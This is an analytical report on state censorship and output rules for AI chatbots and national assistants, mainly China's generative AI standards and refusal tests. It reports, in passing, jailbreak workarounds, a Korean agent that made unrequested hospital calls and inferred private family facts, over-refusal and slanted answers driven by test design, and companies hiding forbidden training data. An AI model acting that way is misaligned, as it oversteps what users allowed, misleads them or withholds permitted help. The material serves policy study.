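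### Fear, friction and flooding

The political scientist Margaret Roberts divides Chinese censorship into three methods. Roberts (2017), in *Testimony before the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission*, described them as follows:

- Fear is the threat of punishment, which makes people censor themselves. China's speech laws are vague enough to cover almost anyone, but the government mostly uses them against journalists, activists, academics and people with large online followings.
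- Friction makes information slower or more expensive to reach without forbidding it. The Great Firewall, which blocks many foreign websites, is the classic example. Anyone can get around it with a virtual private network (VPN), a service that reroutes internet traffic, but that takes some time and money.
- Flooding buries unwelcome information under other material. Roberts and two colleagues estimated that Chinese government workers write about 448 million distracting posts a year under false names, most of them cheerful and many of them timed for a crisis.

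Friction works on most people. In surveys, only 3 to 5 percent of urban residents in China reported using a VPN. Those who knew they could get around the firewall but chose not to mostly said that they had no reason to, didn't know how or found it too much trouble, and very few mentioned fear. Only half of the internet users in one urban survey knew that the firewall existed, and people who run into it may think the page is broken. People who get past it tend to be younger, richer and better educated, so Roberts compares friction to a regressive tax.

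Censorship works much less well when people notice it. In September 2014, during protests in Hong Kong, China suddenly blocked Instagram. Roberts and a co-author believe that people in mainland China responded by downloading millions of VPNs, and that many of these people then went on to use Twitter, Facebook and Wikipedia.

### Rulers who want to look competent

Guriev and Treisman (2019), in *Informational Autocrats*, argue that many authoritarian rulers now depend more on managing information than on terror. They collected data on leaders who came to power after 1945 and ruled a non-democracy for at least five years. The share with more than ten political killings a year fell from 62 percent of those who took office in the 1980s to 28 percent of those who took office in the 2000s. The share who held more than 1,000 political prisoners in their worst year fell from 59 percent for the 1970s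 group to 16 percent for the 2000s group.

They explain this with a game in which the players know different things. The public wants a competent ruler but cannot observe competence directly, while a small, well-informed elite can. An incompetent ruler can censor the elite, pay for its silence or put out propaganda, but each option takes money that could have raised living standards. Open violence would spoil the impression of competence, so the ruler avoids or hides it. Polling gives the idea some support. In authoritarian states, highly educated people are more critical of the government than other citizens are, while in democracies they are less critical.

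Guriev and Treisman also counted words in leaders' speeches. Words about public services made up 0.58 percent of the total for the rulers they call informational autocrats, 0.32 percent for democratic leaders and 0.12 percent for old-style dictators. This evidence is fairly weak because it covers only five informational autocrats and only the speeches that were available. The data on killings and prisoners are stronger, although there are exceptions such as Syria's Bashar al-Assad, who took power in 2000 and averaged nearly 1,500 political killings a year.

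A national assistant appeals to a ruler of this kind because a good free service makes the government look capable and also answers people's questions about how capable the government is. But it is also a risk, since an honest assistant could tell ordinary people what only the elite knew before. Elected politicians want to look competent too, and Guriev and Treisman admit that these politicians' public relations can be hard to tell apart from propaganda.

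### Which posts the censors removed

*How Censorship in China Allows Government Criticism But Silences Collective Expression* (King, Pan and Roberts, 2013) found that censors targeted posts that might help bring people together for collective action, including posts that supported the government. Even vicious criticism of leaders and policies did not make a post more likely to disappear. King, Pan and Roberts used software to collect millions of posts from nearly 1,400 Chinese social media services before the censors could get to them. They then checked which posts had disappeared and compared these with the remaining posts in 85 topic areas.

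During events that could lead to such action, censors removed about 80 percent of posts by critics and supporters alike, compared with about 10 percent on other topics, according to Lantern's summary of the study. Lantern makes software for getting around censorship. When the artist Ai Weiwei was arrested in April 2011, for instance, posts about him and removals both surged, according to Harvard Magazine's *Harvard team probes Chinese censorship of social media*. Some researchers disagree about the motive. *Dilemma of Criticism* contrasts this account with a 2014 study by Tai, who thought the Communist Party tends to ban news that directly threatens its legitimacy.

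If King and colleagues are right, a tester who only asks an assistant to criticize the president could miss most of the censorship. The assistant might write the criticism but refuse to help plan a march or, once it can act for its users, refuse to send out 500 invitations. But a government may tolerate less criticism from a service that carries its own brand than from a stranger's blog post. China's rules for generative AI do cover much more than protest.

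### What people do with uncensored information

Chen and Yang (2019), in *The Impact of Media Censorship*, tested what happens when someone removes the friction of getting past China's firewall. They followed about 1,800 university students in Beijing for 18 months. Around 330 already paid for a tool to get past the firewall. Chen and Yang divided the others at random and gave 963 of them free access to one of the best tools on the market, which took less than a minute to set up. For the first four months, they also encouraged 650 of these 963 students to read foreign news by sending them four newsletters and then four quizzes. Each quiz was worth $2.50, and the answers were on the front page of the Chinese edition of The New York Times.

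Free access alone changed very little. Nearly half the students never used the tool, and fewer than 5 percent of those without encouragement used it to read foreign news, according to *Does Bypassing Internet Censorship in China Change Individual Beliefs, Attitudes, and Behaviors?*, Stanford SCCEI's summary of the study. The encouraged students went from spending almost no time on the Times's Chinese site to 5.6 minutes a week, and kept reading after the quizzes stopped. About 23 percent of the newly exposed students later paid to keep their access.

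Reading uncensored news made these students more sceptical of the government and more pessimistic about the economy. More of them also planned to study abroad, though they were no more likely to plan to protest. Chen and Yang also found that the news spread little between students. If a student had learned about a censored event, her roommate was 12.7 percentage points more likely to answer a question about it correctly, which is too small an effect to inform a whole student population. They concluded that censorship works partly because people who have never had uncensored news underestimate its value.

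Even a large audience for foreign media does not necessarily hurt a ruler. Kern and Hainmueller (2009), in *Opium for the Masses*, studied East Germany, where most people could watch West German television but much of the Dresden district could not, because of its terrain and its distance from the transmitters. They used a once-secret survey of 3,564 mostly young East Germans from the winter before the Berlin Wall fell. Simply comparing viewers with non-viewers would have been misleading, since people who disliked the regime may have been keener to watch. So Kern and Hainmueller compared places instead. In its simplest form, their estimate is

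effect of watching = (support elsewhere − support in Dresden) ÷ (share watching elsewhere − share watching in Dresden),

where "support" is average agreement with statements such as "I feel closely attached to East Germany". Nearly everyone outside Dresden watched at least occasionally, compared with about a third of people in Dresden. The method requires Dresden to have been otherwise similar to the other districts, and it does look similar on 24 social and economic measures and in the results of the 1946 elections.

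Western television raised support for the communist regime by 11 to 15 percent. Viewers were also clearly happier with their options for spending free time, so the most likely explanation is that films and game shows made a dull life more bearable. A later study by Crabtree, Darmofal and Kern, *How did West German TV affect East German protests*, found no evidence that the broadcasts played an important part in mobilizing the 1989 protests.

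An uncensored foreign assistant could have a similar effect. Somebody who uses it to write job applications and plan holidays may become more content with life under an authoritarian government without ever asking it about politics. Television viewers also saw the news between films, but people who use an assistant mostly get news only if they ask for it.

### Facial recognition after unrest

Governments also use AI to watch people, and the best evidence of this concerns cameras. In *AI-tocracy*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) matched reports of unrest in China with government purchases of facial-recognition technology. Their data covered 9,267 incidents and almost 3 million contracts, according to a university press release reprinted by Terra Daily. After unrest, local police bought more high-resolution cameras and more facial-recognition AI, the latter especially in the following quarter.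 They later hired fewer officers.

Showing that the technology reduces unrest is harder, because police buy most of it where they expect trouble. Beraja and colleagues therefore used the weather, which affects how likely people are to protest but is unrelated to police budgets. Weather that usually brings unrest had a smaller effect in places where the police had already bought more AI. AI purchases by other parts of the government made no such difference, so the policing technology is probably the cause.

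The companies also gained. Two years after its first police contract in an area with recent unrest, a company had produced about ten more software products than it otherwise would have, an increase of 48.6 percent. Some of these were for ordinary commercial customers. Beraja and colleagues do not claim that AI is the main source of China's political stability. A follow-up on trade, *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2025), found that autocracies and weak democracies are especially likely to import Chinese surveillance AI after unrest at home.

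This evidence concerns purchases by police forces, not chatbots that ministries provide as a public benefit, but it suggests when a government would be most tempted to look at an assistant's records. Cameras can identify people who attended a march, and conversations from the week before might identify people who were thinking of going.

### The same methods in an assistant

A refusal adds friction. If an assistant will not discuss an opposition party, the user can search the web or open another chatbot, but this takes a few minutes, and the figures on VPN use suggest that many people won't bother. People can see a refusal, however, and Roberts found in online experiments that people who experienced censorship were less willing to support it afterwards. The wording of a refusal therefore matters, because a vague apology lets users assume that the software isn't very good. According to *OpenAI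 in talks with Abu Dhabi’s G42 to create specialized ChatGPT version* (Albergotti, 2026), OpenAI plans to tell users of the ordinary ChatGPT in the United Arab Emirates when local law restricts an answer, so they will at least know what has happened.

A slanted answer from an assistant can have the same effect as flooding a site with posts, using far less text. China's government needs hundreds of millions of posts because other people's posts stay on the page beside its own, where a determined reader can still find them. An assistant writes the entire answer, so the reader sees no competing posts beside it.

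An omission in a single answer is also hard to notice. Suppose a bridge collapses, partly because the mayor gave the contract to a friend, and any one source has an 80 percent chance of leaving the friend out. Someone who reads five independent sources will come across the friend with a probability of

1 − 0.8⁵ ≈ 67 percent,

but someone who reads one answer has only a 20 percent chance. The real gap is smaller, since newspapers copy from one another and few people open five of them. An assistant that searches the web might even read twenty articles and mention the friend when a hurried reader would have missed him. But if somebody has trained or instructed it to protect the mayor, it doesn't matter how many articles it reads. On a page of search results, a dead link or a missing newspaper can make a reader suspicious. A well-written paragraph has no visible gap, and links to sources help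 only the people who click on them.

People can compare their newspaper's front page with a neighbour's copy, but a chatbot gives different people different answers, partly by chance. If a provider knew its users' names, it could give journalists franker or more guarded answers than everyone else, and the usual variation in answers would make this difficult to prove. There is no public evidence that any national assistant does this.

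Fear would come from the assistant's records of conversations. In China the government has mostly used fear against prominent people, but a conversation stored under a real name could make anyone careful, even if no official ever reads it. Recording does not always deter people. Chen and Yang told their students that the tool logged their browsing, and 77 percent of the men and 62 percent of the women still used it to visit a pornographic site at least once. But the log identified them only by a participant number. The East German researchers whose survey Kern and Hainmueller used also tried to protect anonymity, by handing out unmarked questionnaires to whole groups and collecting them in a sealed urn. An account that starts with a national identity check gives people much less reason to feel anonymous.

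### Who can see the conversations

The company that runs an assistant receives everything the user types, because its computers need the text to produce an answer. The law, the contract and the design of the service determine how long the company keeps the text and who else may read it. Most of what governments have published is about enrolment and features, so people can easily overestimate or underestimate governments' access to what users type.

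| | Documented | Planned or proposed | Possible, but without public evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malta | Enrolment through the national identity system; a public authority distributes subscriptions | | Officials reading conversations |
| South Korea | Closed trial of the services | Location detection; links to tax and certificate services; a reward for sharing usage records | Officials reading conversations or combining them with tax and health files |
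| United Arab Emirates | AI helps officials check food imports | AI agents in government offices | Officials reading residents' ordinary ChatGPT conversations |

In Malta, the authority that distributes the subscriptions presumably knows who has received one, but this does not reveal what they ask. The Next Web's account of the deal mentions neither a government right to read conversations nor a ban on doing so. It does mention that ChatGPT has added advertising and personal finance tools, so a user who connects a bank account could be giving OpenAI financial data as well as text. European Union data law, which applies in Malta, requires a legal basis and a specific purpose for using personal data, and gives extra protection to information about health, religion and political opinions. But governments can make exceptions for reasons such as criminal investigations, so the law does not guarantee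 that officials will never see a conversation.

South Korea's assistants will be able to connect much more information about a person, because they will detect location and link to tax and certificate services. Even when someone uses SK Telecom's service by ordinary phone call, the company can match the phone number to a customer if the caller has a contract with it. Suppose a woman tells her assistant that she is leaving her husband and asks for a copy of her residence record. The government office needs her name and the type of document, but it doesn't need the conversation and would receive it only if the operator sent it. The operator would have both the conversation and the details of her request.

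The rules for these connections were unfinished a month before the launch. In a survey of 1,000 adults reported by 이구순 (2026) in *전국민 무료 '모두의 AI' 내달 출시*, 38.6 percent wanted to use the assistant for public services and benefits. But an industry source told 이구순 that the government had no common standard for how much public data the privately built assistants may access, or which official systems. Public bodies say they cannot simply open their records to private companies, and each use must comply with existing law. The government planned to settle the details after the closed trial. Song Kyung-hee, who heads the country's privacy commission, said in September that one-time consent is not enough when an AI agent acts for someone. Song thinks an organisation should keep checking how the agent uses its powers and be able to prove that this use is proper.

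Agents make this more urgent. *'모두의 AI'도 에이전트 부작용 대비* (이, 2026) reports that Pickle, a popular Korean agent, phoned hospitals to make appointments users had not asked for and worked out private facts about users' families from connected data. Park Yun-kyu, head of NIPA, a public agency that helps manage AI for All, said its planners had not originally given such problems much weight. The three operators are now discussing joint measures on privacy and security.

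It is also unclear whether the companies will train their models on what people type. The legal column *개인정보를 활용한 AI 학습, 반드시 동의가 필요할까?* (방, 2026) reports that clients preparing AI services most often ask whether they may do this with users' data. President Lee's data dividend would give people a reason to agree. It would also mean keeping records that a company might otherwise delete, and a later government could try to obtain them for another purpose.

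Legal protection looks weakest in the Gulf. Toukan (2025) writes in *The Gulf's AI Rise and the Risk of Entrenching Authoritarianism* that the region's AI rules are mostly non-binding strategies and ethical guidelines, and that its governments have used technology for surveillance and to pursue critics abroad. That record is a good reason to ask for firm guarantees, but it is not evidence that the Emirati government reads ChatGPT conversations. Officials who use the government's separate version of ChatGPT may well enter information about residents.

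### Are assistants harder to censor than social media?

Albergotti thinks governments will find AI models much harder to control than social media. A model can answer the same question differently each time, so nobody can check every answer in advance. Users can "jailbreak" a model by wording a request to get past its restrictions. People can also download open models, some small enough to run on a phone, where no government or company can filter the answers. Opposition groups could hand out their own versions.

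All of this matters a great deal to a dissident who is willing to make an effort, but a government does not need to control every answer. There are many ways around the Great Firewall, yet most people stay behind it. A jailbreak or a downloaded model takes about as much trouble as a VPN, and half of Chen and Yang's students did not use a free, fast VPN-like tool that was ready in a minute. Albergotti also expects plenty of business from people who just want to get more done and have no interest in asking sensitive questions. They would have the least reason to look for another assistant.

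Unpredictable answers are a more serious problem for a censor. Thousands of people can see a screenshot of a single frank answer about a scandal, and the government's brand on it would make it more embarrassing. A cautious operator could block the whole subject, but that would make the censorship easier to notice. Still, if the assistant gives the official version nine times out of ten, most people who ask once will get it.

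The argument that assistants are hard to control is strongest where people already have something to compare them with. Chinese users who were used to Instagram looked for VPNs when they lost access to it. A Maltese student who has used ChatGPT for years would probably notice if it suddenly stopped discussing a minister. But a Korean pensioner whose first assistant had always avoided the subject might assume that all assistants do.

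## China's rules for what generative AI may say

The major American models are mostly unavailable in China (Woo, 2025, *Beijing Worries AI Threatens Party Rule*, The Wall Street Journal), so people there cannot easily compare their chatbots with foreign ones. The same rules apply to every chatbot that a company offers to the Chinese public.

In China, companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek run competing chatbots under government regulation, whereas Malta and South Korea each provide one national assistant. No other country has documented its output rules as fully as China. An output rule is a law, standard or contract term about what an AI system must or must not say. China's rules specify even the number of test questions, so they show how a government can turn a political preference into a percentage that a company has to reach.

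### What the law requires

China's internet regulator (the Cyberspace Administration of China) and six other government bodies issued the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* on 10 July 2023. The Measures took effect that August and cover services offered to the public in mainland China. They do not apply to a university or company that develops or uses a model without offering it to the public.

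Article 4 gives both providers and users five duties:

1. They must uphold the "core socialist values", an official list of twelve that includes prosperity, harmony and patriotism. They must not produce content that incites subversion, endangers national security, harms the nation's image, or undermines national unity or social stability. The same ban covers terrorism, ethnic hatred, violence, obscenity and "fake and harmful information".
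2. They must prevent discrimination, for example by ethnicity, faith, sex, age or health.
3. They must respect intellectual property and business ethics.
4. They must respect other people's health, reputation, privacy and similar interests.
5. They must make services more transparent and answers more accurate and reliable.

Much of this would be unremarkable in a democracy. The main problem is the first duty, because a true statement can harm a nation's image. Suppose a user asks how officials handled a mine disaster, and the accurate answer is that they hid the number of deaths. The fifth duty favours telling her, but the first may forbid it, and Article 4 does not rank them. A company that needs the regulator's approval has good reason to put the first duty ahead of the fifth.

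The Measures protect users from companies better than from the state. Article 11 requires companies to keep what users type confidential and bars them from collecting unnecessary personal information. But Article 14 requires a company that discovers someone using its service for illegal activities to act against that user, keep the records and report to the authorities.

### The standards behind the law

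The Measures contain no thresholds or test methods. TC260, the national committee for cybersecurity standards, supplied these in a technical document, TC260-003, *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024). A national standard followed, GB/T 45654-2025, the State Administration for Market Regulation's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025). According to its English translation, the government issued it on 25 April 2025 and it took effect on 1 November 2025. Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei and DeepSeek helped draft the standard, alongside universities and a research institute of the police ministry.

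Only the Measures legally bind companies. The "T" in GB/T marks a recommended standard, so missing one of its thresholds does not in itself break the law. But the standard's introduction says it supports filing, the procedure by which a company gets a public chatbot accepted. Bit Wise, a pseudonymous writer for the newsletter ChinaTalk, therefore expected the standard to become binding in practice. Bit Wise's explainer, *China's GenAI Content Security Standard*, was based on a May 2024 draft.

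The final text is looser than TC260-003 in several places. The 2024 document put all its test numbers in the main text and made its list of risks a formal part of the requirements. The 2025 standard keeps some numbers in the main text but moves the list and the refusal thresholds to appendices marked "for reference". It also drops four earlier provisions:

- a ban on training with information that the authorities have blocked;
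- a rule that anyone building on another company's foundation model must choose one that has completed filing;
- an instruction to steer conversations towards "positive" content;
- a warning about long-term dangers, such as AI that deceives people or copies itself.

### Thirty-one risks in five categories

Both documents list the same 31 risks. Companies have to look for all of them, but some tests cover only the first two categories, which contain 17 of the risks. The table gives the minimum coverage for each risk in the 2025 standard.

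| Category | Risks | Examples | Blocked keywords per risk | Questions per risk in the output test | Questions per risk in the refusal test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violating core socialist values | 8 | Subversion, harm to the national image, separatism, terrorism, pornography | 200 | 50 | 20 |
| Discrimination | 9 | Ethnicity, belief, gender, age, health | 100 | 50 | 20 |
| Commercial violations | 5 | Copyright, trade secrets, unfair competition | None | 20 | None |
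| Violating other people's rights | 7 | Privacy, defamation, danger to physical or mental health | None | 20 | None |
| Failing the needs of sensitive services | 2 | Grossly inaccurate or useless answers, for example in medicine or finance | None | 20 | None |

Bit Wise concluded from this pattern that political censorship is the standard's main purpose. That is broadly right, although the first category also includes terrorism and pornography, which most governments restrict. Gaps in the table also support the conclusion. A company must test whether its chatbot refuses to help undermine national unity, but the refusal test doesn't have to include any questions about invading someone's privacy or endangering their health.

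### Preparing a chatbot for approval

#### Training data

Before collecting any text, a company must take a random sample from each source, such as a website or an open dataset. It must reject the whole source if more than 5 percent of the content is "illegal and unhealthy", a label that covers the first four categories of risk. After collecting the data, the company must sample each source again and apply the same limit.

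Because the rule applies to whole sources, it can exclude much more than the offending text. If 6 percent of a foreign newspaper's articles criticize the Communist Party in ways that count as illegal, the company cannot use any of the paper's articles, including its football reports and recipes.

The company then filters all the data it has kept. In the suggested check, people read at least 4,000 random items, and at least 96 percent must be free of the listed risks. Software checks at least a tenth of the data, and at least 98 percent of that sample must pass.

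Developers still want foreign text because it makes their models better. Woo reported that Chinese companies train on foreign sites such as Wikipedia, which discuss subjects that are taboo in China, and that some filter out sensitive pages with keywords and blacklists. Alibaba argued in April 2024 for fewer controls on training data and more on output, according to Bit Wise. A model's training data would then include more about forbidden subjects, and the company would have to do more to keep them out of its output.

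#### Annotation

Annotators label or write training examples. The standard separates annotation that makes a model more capable from annotation that makes it safer, and requires written rules for each. The company checks a sample from every batch of capability annotations, while a second person has to approve every safety annotation.

The people who write the safety rules have considerable influence over the answers. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, translated a draft companion standard, *Generative Artificial Intelligence Data Annotation Safety Specifications*, and notes that "safety" in it includes censoring criticism of Party rule and unflattering accounts of China. Bit Wise reported that the draft would have required at least 30 percent of all annotations to concern safety. China issued the final version in April 2025, but CSET had not found a public copy of the full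 text, so it is unclear whether the 30 percent rule survived.

#### Keywords and test questions

Next, the company compiles a library of at least 10,000 keywords for finding unwanted material in training data, users' questions and the model's answers. The minimums in the table add up to 2,500 (8 × 200 + 9 × 100), so the company decides how to distribute the other 7,500. The company must update the library at least once a week.

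It also writes at least 2,000 questions for testing the model's answers and updates them monthly. People judge the answers to at least 1,000 of these, and software judges the answers to another sample of at least 1,000. At least 90 percent of the answers must contain none of the 31 risks.

This 90 percent threshold is in the main text of the 2025 standard. It applies to the model's output before any other software changes it, so a company cannot pass by putting a strict output filter on an otherwise unrestricted model.

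The rules set no separate threshold for accuracy. Companies must use technical measures to bring answers closer to "common scientific knowledge and mainstream perception". The two will usually match on questions about chemistry, but on questions about religion or family life, "mainstream perception" favours the cultural majority over users who belong to a minority.

### The refusal test

The main text requires a chatbot to refuse questions that are "obviously extreme" or obviously meant to produce illegal and unhealthy content, and to answer all others. To test this, the company writes two more sets of at least 500 questions each, one of questions the chatbot should refuse and one of questions it should answer.

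The second set must include at least 20 questions on each of 13 subjects. Nine are about China: its political system, beliefs, image, culture, customs, ethnic groups, geography, history and heroic martyrs (the official term for people who died for the country). The other four are gender, age, occupation and health.

The company draws at least 300 questions from each set. The chatbot must refuse at least 95 percent of the forbidden questions, or 285 of 300. It may refuse at most 5 percent of the permitted ones, or 15 of 300.

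A sample of 300 is small enough for luck to matter. Suppose a chatbot would refuse 93 percent of all possible forbidden questions, which is below the threshold. It passes if it answers no more than 15 of the 300 in its sample. If the questions are independent of one another, the probability is

P(pass) = Σ C(300, k) × 0.07ᵏ × 0.93³⁰⁰⁻ᵏ ≈ 0.10,

where the sum runs from k = 0 to k = 15, k is the number of forbidden questions the chatbot answers, and C(300, k) is the number of ways to choose k questions out of 300. An inadequate chatbot of this kind would therefore pass about one time in ten. The standard does not limit how often a company may repeat the test, and with five fresh samples the chance of passing at least once rises to about 42 percent.

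A chatbot that meets the threshold can also fail by chance. By the same formula, one with a true refusal rate of exactly 95 percent passes only 57 percent of the time, while one with a rate of 97 percent passes 98 percent of the time. NetEase, a Chinese technology company that helps others comply, recommends demonstrating a rate of at least 97 percent, though its stated reason is that provincial regulators often demand higher scores than the standard does.

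#### What the cap on false refusals does

Without the cap on refusals, the safest chatbot would be one that refused every question about politics. The cap benefits users because a filter that blocked every mention of the Party would fail the test, so a student who asks how China's legislature works should usually get an answer.

But the cap sets no standard for how complete an answer must be. Suppose the set of permitted questions includes "Why does China have one ruling party?" A refusal counts against the company. A frank answer that includes the critics' case could also count against it in the output test, as harm to the national image. An answer that repeats the official explanation is safe in both tests. The cap therefore gives companies a reason to replace refusals with slanted answers, which users are less likely to notice. Chinese models appear to do both. *China's AI chatbots censor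 politically sensitive questions, study finds* (Desmarais, 2026) describes a study that found them more likely than foreign models to refuse political questions or answer them inaccurately.

The cap is also too loose to protect every subject. The required 20 history questions make up 4 percent of a set of 500. A chatbot that refused all 20 and answered everything else would average 12 false refusals in a sample of 300 and pass about 95 percent of the time. A separate limit for each subject would prevent this.

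Companies choose the questions, and the standard contains no examples. A cautious company can put a difficult question about history in the forbidden set or leave it out. The score then measures how well the chatbot follows the company's interpretation of the rules, which may be stricter than the government's.

The tests also do little to check whether users can get around a refusal. Bit Wise pointed out that they consist of simple questions and answers and don't require testers to try to trick the model. A user who is refused an answer about the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests could then ask for examples of "false" foreign reports about them. Bit Wise added that tricks this simple do not work on Chinese chatbots in practice, because companies add other controls.

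### Filing and the regulator's own tests

Passing these tests is not enough to get a chatbot approved. Bit Wise described the procedure in *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*, using official documents and interviews with Chinese lawyers between April and June 2024. A company usually starts with an algorithm registration, which is largely a formality and dates from earlier rules for recommendation systems. A chatbot for the public then goes through a much harder filing for large models.

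For this, the company submits its own safety assessment, user agreement, annotation rules, list of blocked keywords and test questions. It also gives the provincial branch of the internet regulator test accounts, so that officials can question the chatbot before its public release. If they dislike its answers, the company fine-tunes the model and officials test it again, sometimes over several rounds.

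Nobody outside the process knows exactly what officials ask. The lawyers agreed that content would be the main concern but differed on whether provincial offices run the tests themselves. Some said the regulator uses outside agencies.

The repeated rounds of review give the government more influence than the published standard does. The standard sets a threshold that applies to every company and that outsiders can read, but during a review an official can privately object to a single answer. The company then changes the model, and users see only the result. The regulator publishes only successful filings, and one lawyer said a company cannot really fail because it can always adjust the model and try again.

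Companies whose apps simply call someone else's approved model can register the app with the local office, which is easier than filing. By 31 October 2026, 1,245 services had completed filing and 955 apps or features had been registered, according to the Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). Each app must display the name of the model it uses and its filing or registration number. This lets users find out which company's model they are using, but not what the company has trained it to avoid.

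Foreign companies also have to file. In November 2026 Apple completed a filing to extend its Apple Intelligence service to tablets and laptops, according to a headline on the page of Yicai's *国家网信办：9月至10月新增133款生成式人工智能服务在国家网信办完成备案* (2026). Article 20 lets the regulator have a service blocked if it is offered from abroad and breaks the rules.

### Monitoring and enforcement after release

Companies must check what users type into a public chatbot as well as what the model answers. TC260-003 required measures such as suspending anyone who entered illegal or unhealthy content three times in a row or five times in a day. The 2025 standard lets each company set its own limits, which it must announce, but users still have a reason to censor themselves.

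Companies also employ staff who follow national policy and improve the answers accordingly. With the weekly keyword updates, this lets a new political instruction affect the answers users see within days, without any change in the law. Companies must arrange another safety assessment after an "important" update to the model, but the standard does not define "important".

The 2025 standard also added rules for AI that runs on a phone or other device. The provider must include a keyword filter that updates itself when the device is online, and must keep safety logs that the device can upload or export. The provider can therefore control an assistant even when it runs without the provider's servers. It would still lack this control over a model that someone downloads and installs privately, and Woo reported that much of the censorship disappeared when American researchers ran Chinese models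 on their own computers.

Enforcement increased in 2026. A national campaign that began in April targeted unfiled models, weak content filters, missing labels on AI-generated material and deliberate corruption of training data. In its first phase, the authorities took action against more than 14,000 websites, apps and agents, removed more than 6 million pieces of content and took down nine open-source datasets, according to Xinhua's *中央网信办深入开展“清朗·整治AI应用乱象”专项行动第一阶段工作* (2026). Alibaba improved its keyword blocking, and Zhipu, another developer, built a system to detect when users' intentions change during a long conversation. Huawei's app store began checking whether AI apps had completed filing. The campaign also covered ordinary fraud and security problems, and the totals do not show how much of the removed content was political.

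Penalties in individual cases can be mild. In September 2026 the regulator described a company in Jiangsu province whose two websites passed users' questions to several AI models without a safety assessment. The company received a warning and an order to correct the problem, according to Xinhua's *国家网信办发布近期网络安全等领域执法典型案例* (2026). In Sichuan, the authorities took a chatbot offline because it lacked labels and a safety assessment. These companies had skipped required steps, and the published accounts do not mention any political answers from their services.

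The law may soon change. In July 2026 the Cyberspace Administration of China published a second draft of new rules for all internet information services in *国家互联网信息办公室关于《互联网信息服务管理办法（修订草案征求意见稿）》再次公开征求意见的通知* (2026), with comments due by 2 August. Article 3 of the draft would require providers to uphold the leadership of the Communist Party as well as the core socialist values, whereas Article 4 of the Interim Measures names only the values. According to Yicai's *国家网信办就《互联网信息服务管理办法（修订草案征求意见稿）》再次公开征求意见* (2026), a new section on AI would require labels on generated content and prohibit using algorithms to disrupt public opinion. The draft would also require services to meet mandatory national standards, but this would not make the thresholds in GB/T 45654 binding, because that standard is only recommended.

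### How heavy is the burden on developers?

Bit Wise noted that two specialists in Chinese AI policy have described the filing system in nearly opposite ways. Angela Zhang wrote that many companies only have to register their safety assessments with a local office. Matt Sheehan thinks regulators turned registration into something closer to a licence by withholding acceptance until a model satisfied them.

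Reports from companies suggest that compliance is a heavy burden. In July 2024 The Wall Street Journal reported that the regulator expected companies to prepare 20,000 to 70,000 questions for testing a model's answers, 10 to 35 times the 2,000 in the standard. Companies also had to submit 5,000 to 10,000 questions that the model would refuse, about half of them on political ideology and criticism of the Party, according to the passage quoted in Language Log's *Government dampers on AI in the PRC*. At 100 questions a day, one person would need 200 to 700 working days to write the first set, although a language model can now draft them much faster. *Characterizing the Implementation of Censorship Policies in Chinese LLM Services* (Ablove, Chandrashekaran and colleagues, 2026) calls compliance a "unique and complex challenge".

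Companies run the standard's tests themselves, and some may cheat. An anonymous technology worker in Beijing said in ChinaTalk that companies can train on forbidden data and conceal it. The regulator has also promised to make filing cheaper. Woo reported that officials worry about holding back the industry and that Chinese models score well in international rankings despite the censorship.

The number of approvals is the best evidence that the filing requirement has not severely restricted the industry. China had 190 successful filings in August 2024 and 1,245 by the end of October 2026, an average increase of about 40 a month, rising to about 66 a month in September and October 2026. These figures do not include companies that gave up or show how long the others waited.

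Zhang's description now fits a company that builds an app on an approved model, while Sheehan's fits one that releases its own model to the public. The burden is therefore heaviest for a relatively small group of developers, and large companies can absorb it most easily. Although an app maker's burden is light, its users still get whatever refusals and slant the developer trained into the model to get it approved.

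## Output rules in other countries

A Chinese chatbot has to reach fixed scores on tests of its answers before the public can use it. The rules in this section set no such scores. They work through purchasing contracts, court orders, labels and ordinary criminal law, and they fall into four kinds:

- Bans on illegal content cover categories such as insults to the president or attacks on religion. Many of these laws are older than chatbots.
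- Duties to promote stated values require a model to fit an official list of beliefs or virtues.
- Demands for neutrality forbid a model to favour one political side.
- Duties to label or disclose require a company to reveal that a machine produced an answer, or how the company shaped it.

These rules are likely to affect answers in different ways. Bans mostly lead to refusals, because a company that fears a penalty will decline anything close to a banned subject. A duty to promote values encourages slant. A demand for neutrality may remove a slant or replace it with another, depending on who judges the answers. A label doesn't change the answer. China combines bans with a duty to uphold official values.

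| | Legal basis | Who is bound | What the rule forbids or requires | How officials check | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Executive order of July 2025 and budget office guidance | Federal agencies, and vendors through their contracts | Truthful and politically neutral answers | Vendors' documents, users' complaints, agencies' own tests | Loss of the contract, plus the cost of removing the model |
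| Russia | AI law that the lower house passed in July 2026 | Developers of large models | Traditional values, for models with an official status; labels on generated sound and images | Confirmation that a model complies | No official status without confirmation |
| European Union | AI Act, Articles 5 and 50 | Companies that supply or use AI | Notice that the user is dealing with AI; no harmful manipulation | Investigation by regulators | Up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million for missing notices, more for manipulation |
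| South Korea | AI Basic Act | AI businesses | Notice and labels for generative AI | Investigation by the science ministry | Up to 30 million won |
| Saudi Arabia | Anti-Cyber Crime Law, Article 6 | Everyone | No material that harms public order, religious values, public morals or privacy | Prosecution afterwards | Up to five years in prison and 3 million riyals |
| United Arab Emirates | Cybercrime law of 2021 | Everyone | No false news or content that damages the state's reputation | Prosecution afterwards | Prison and fines |
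| Turkey | Internet law, Article 8/A, and laws against insult | Platforms and internet providers; individuals for insults | No content that threatens national security or public order | Court orders against particular posts | Removal or blocking; up to four years in prison for insults |

### The American order on "woke AI"

President Trump signed Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Federal Register, 2025), on 23 July 2025. It allows federal agencies to buy only large language models that follow two principles. "Truth-seeking" requires a model to answer factual questions truthfully and indicate uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. "Ideological neutrality" requires that it not manipulate its answers in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI".

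DEI stands for diversity, equity and inclusion. The order's definition includes distorting facts about race or sex, which almost nobody would defend, but also "incorporation of concepts like" unconscious bias and systemic racism, which many social scientists study. The order explains its purpose with three complaints about unnamed AI models. One model changed the race or sex of popes, Vikings and America's founders in images. Another refused to make images celebrating the achievements of white people but made them for other groups. A third generated the claim that a user should not "misgender" someone even to prevent a nuclear apocalypse.

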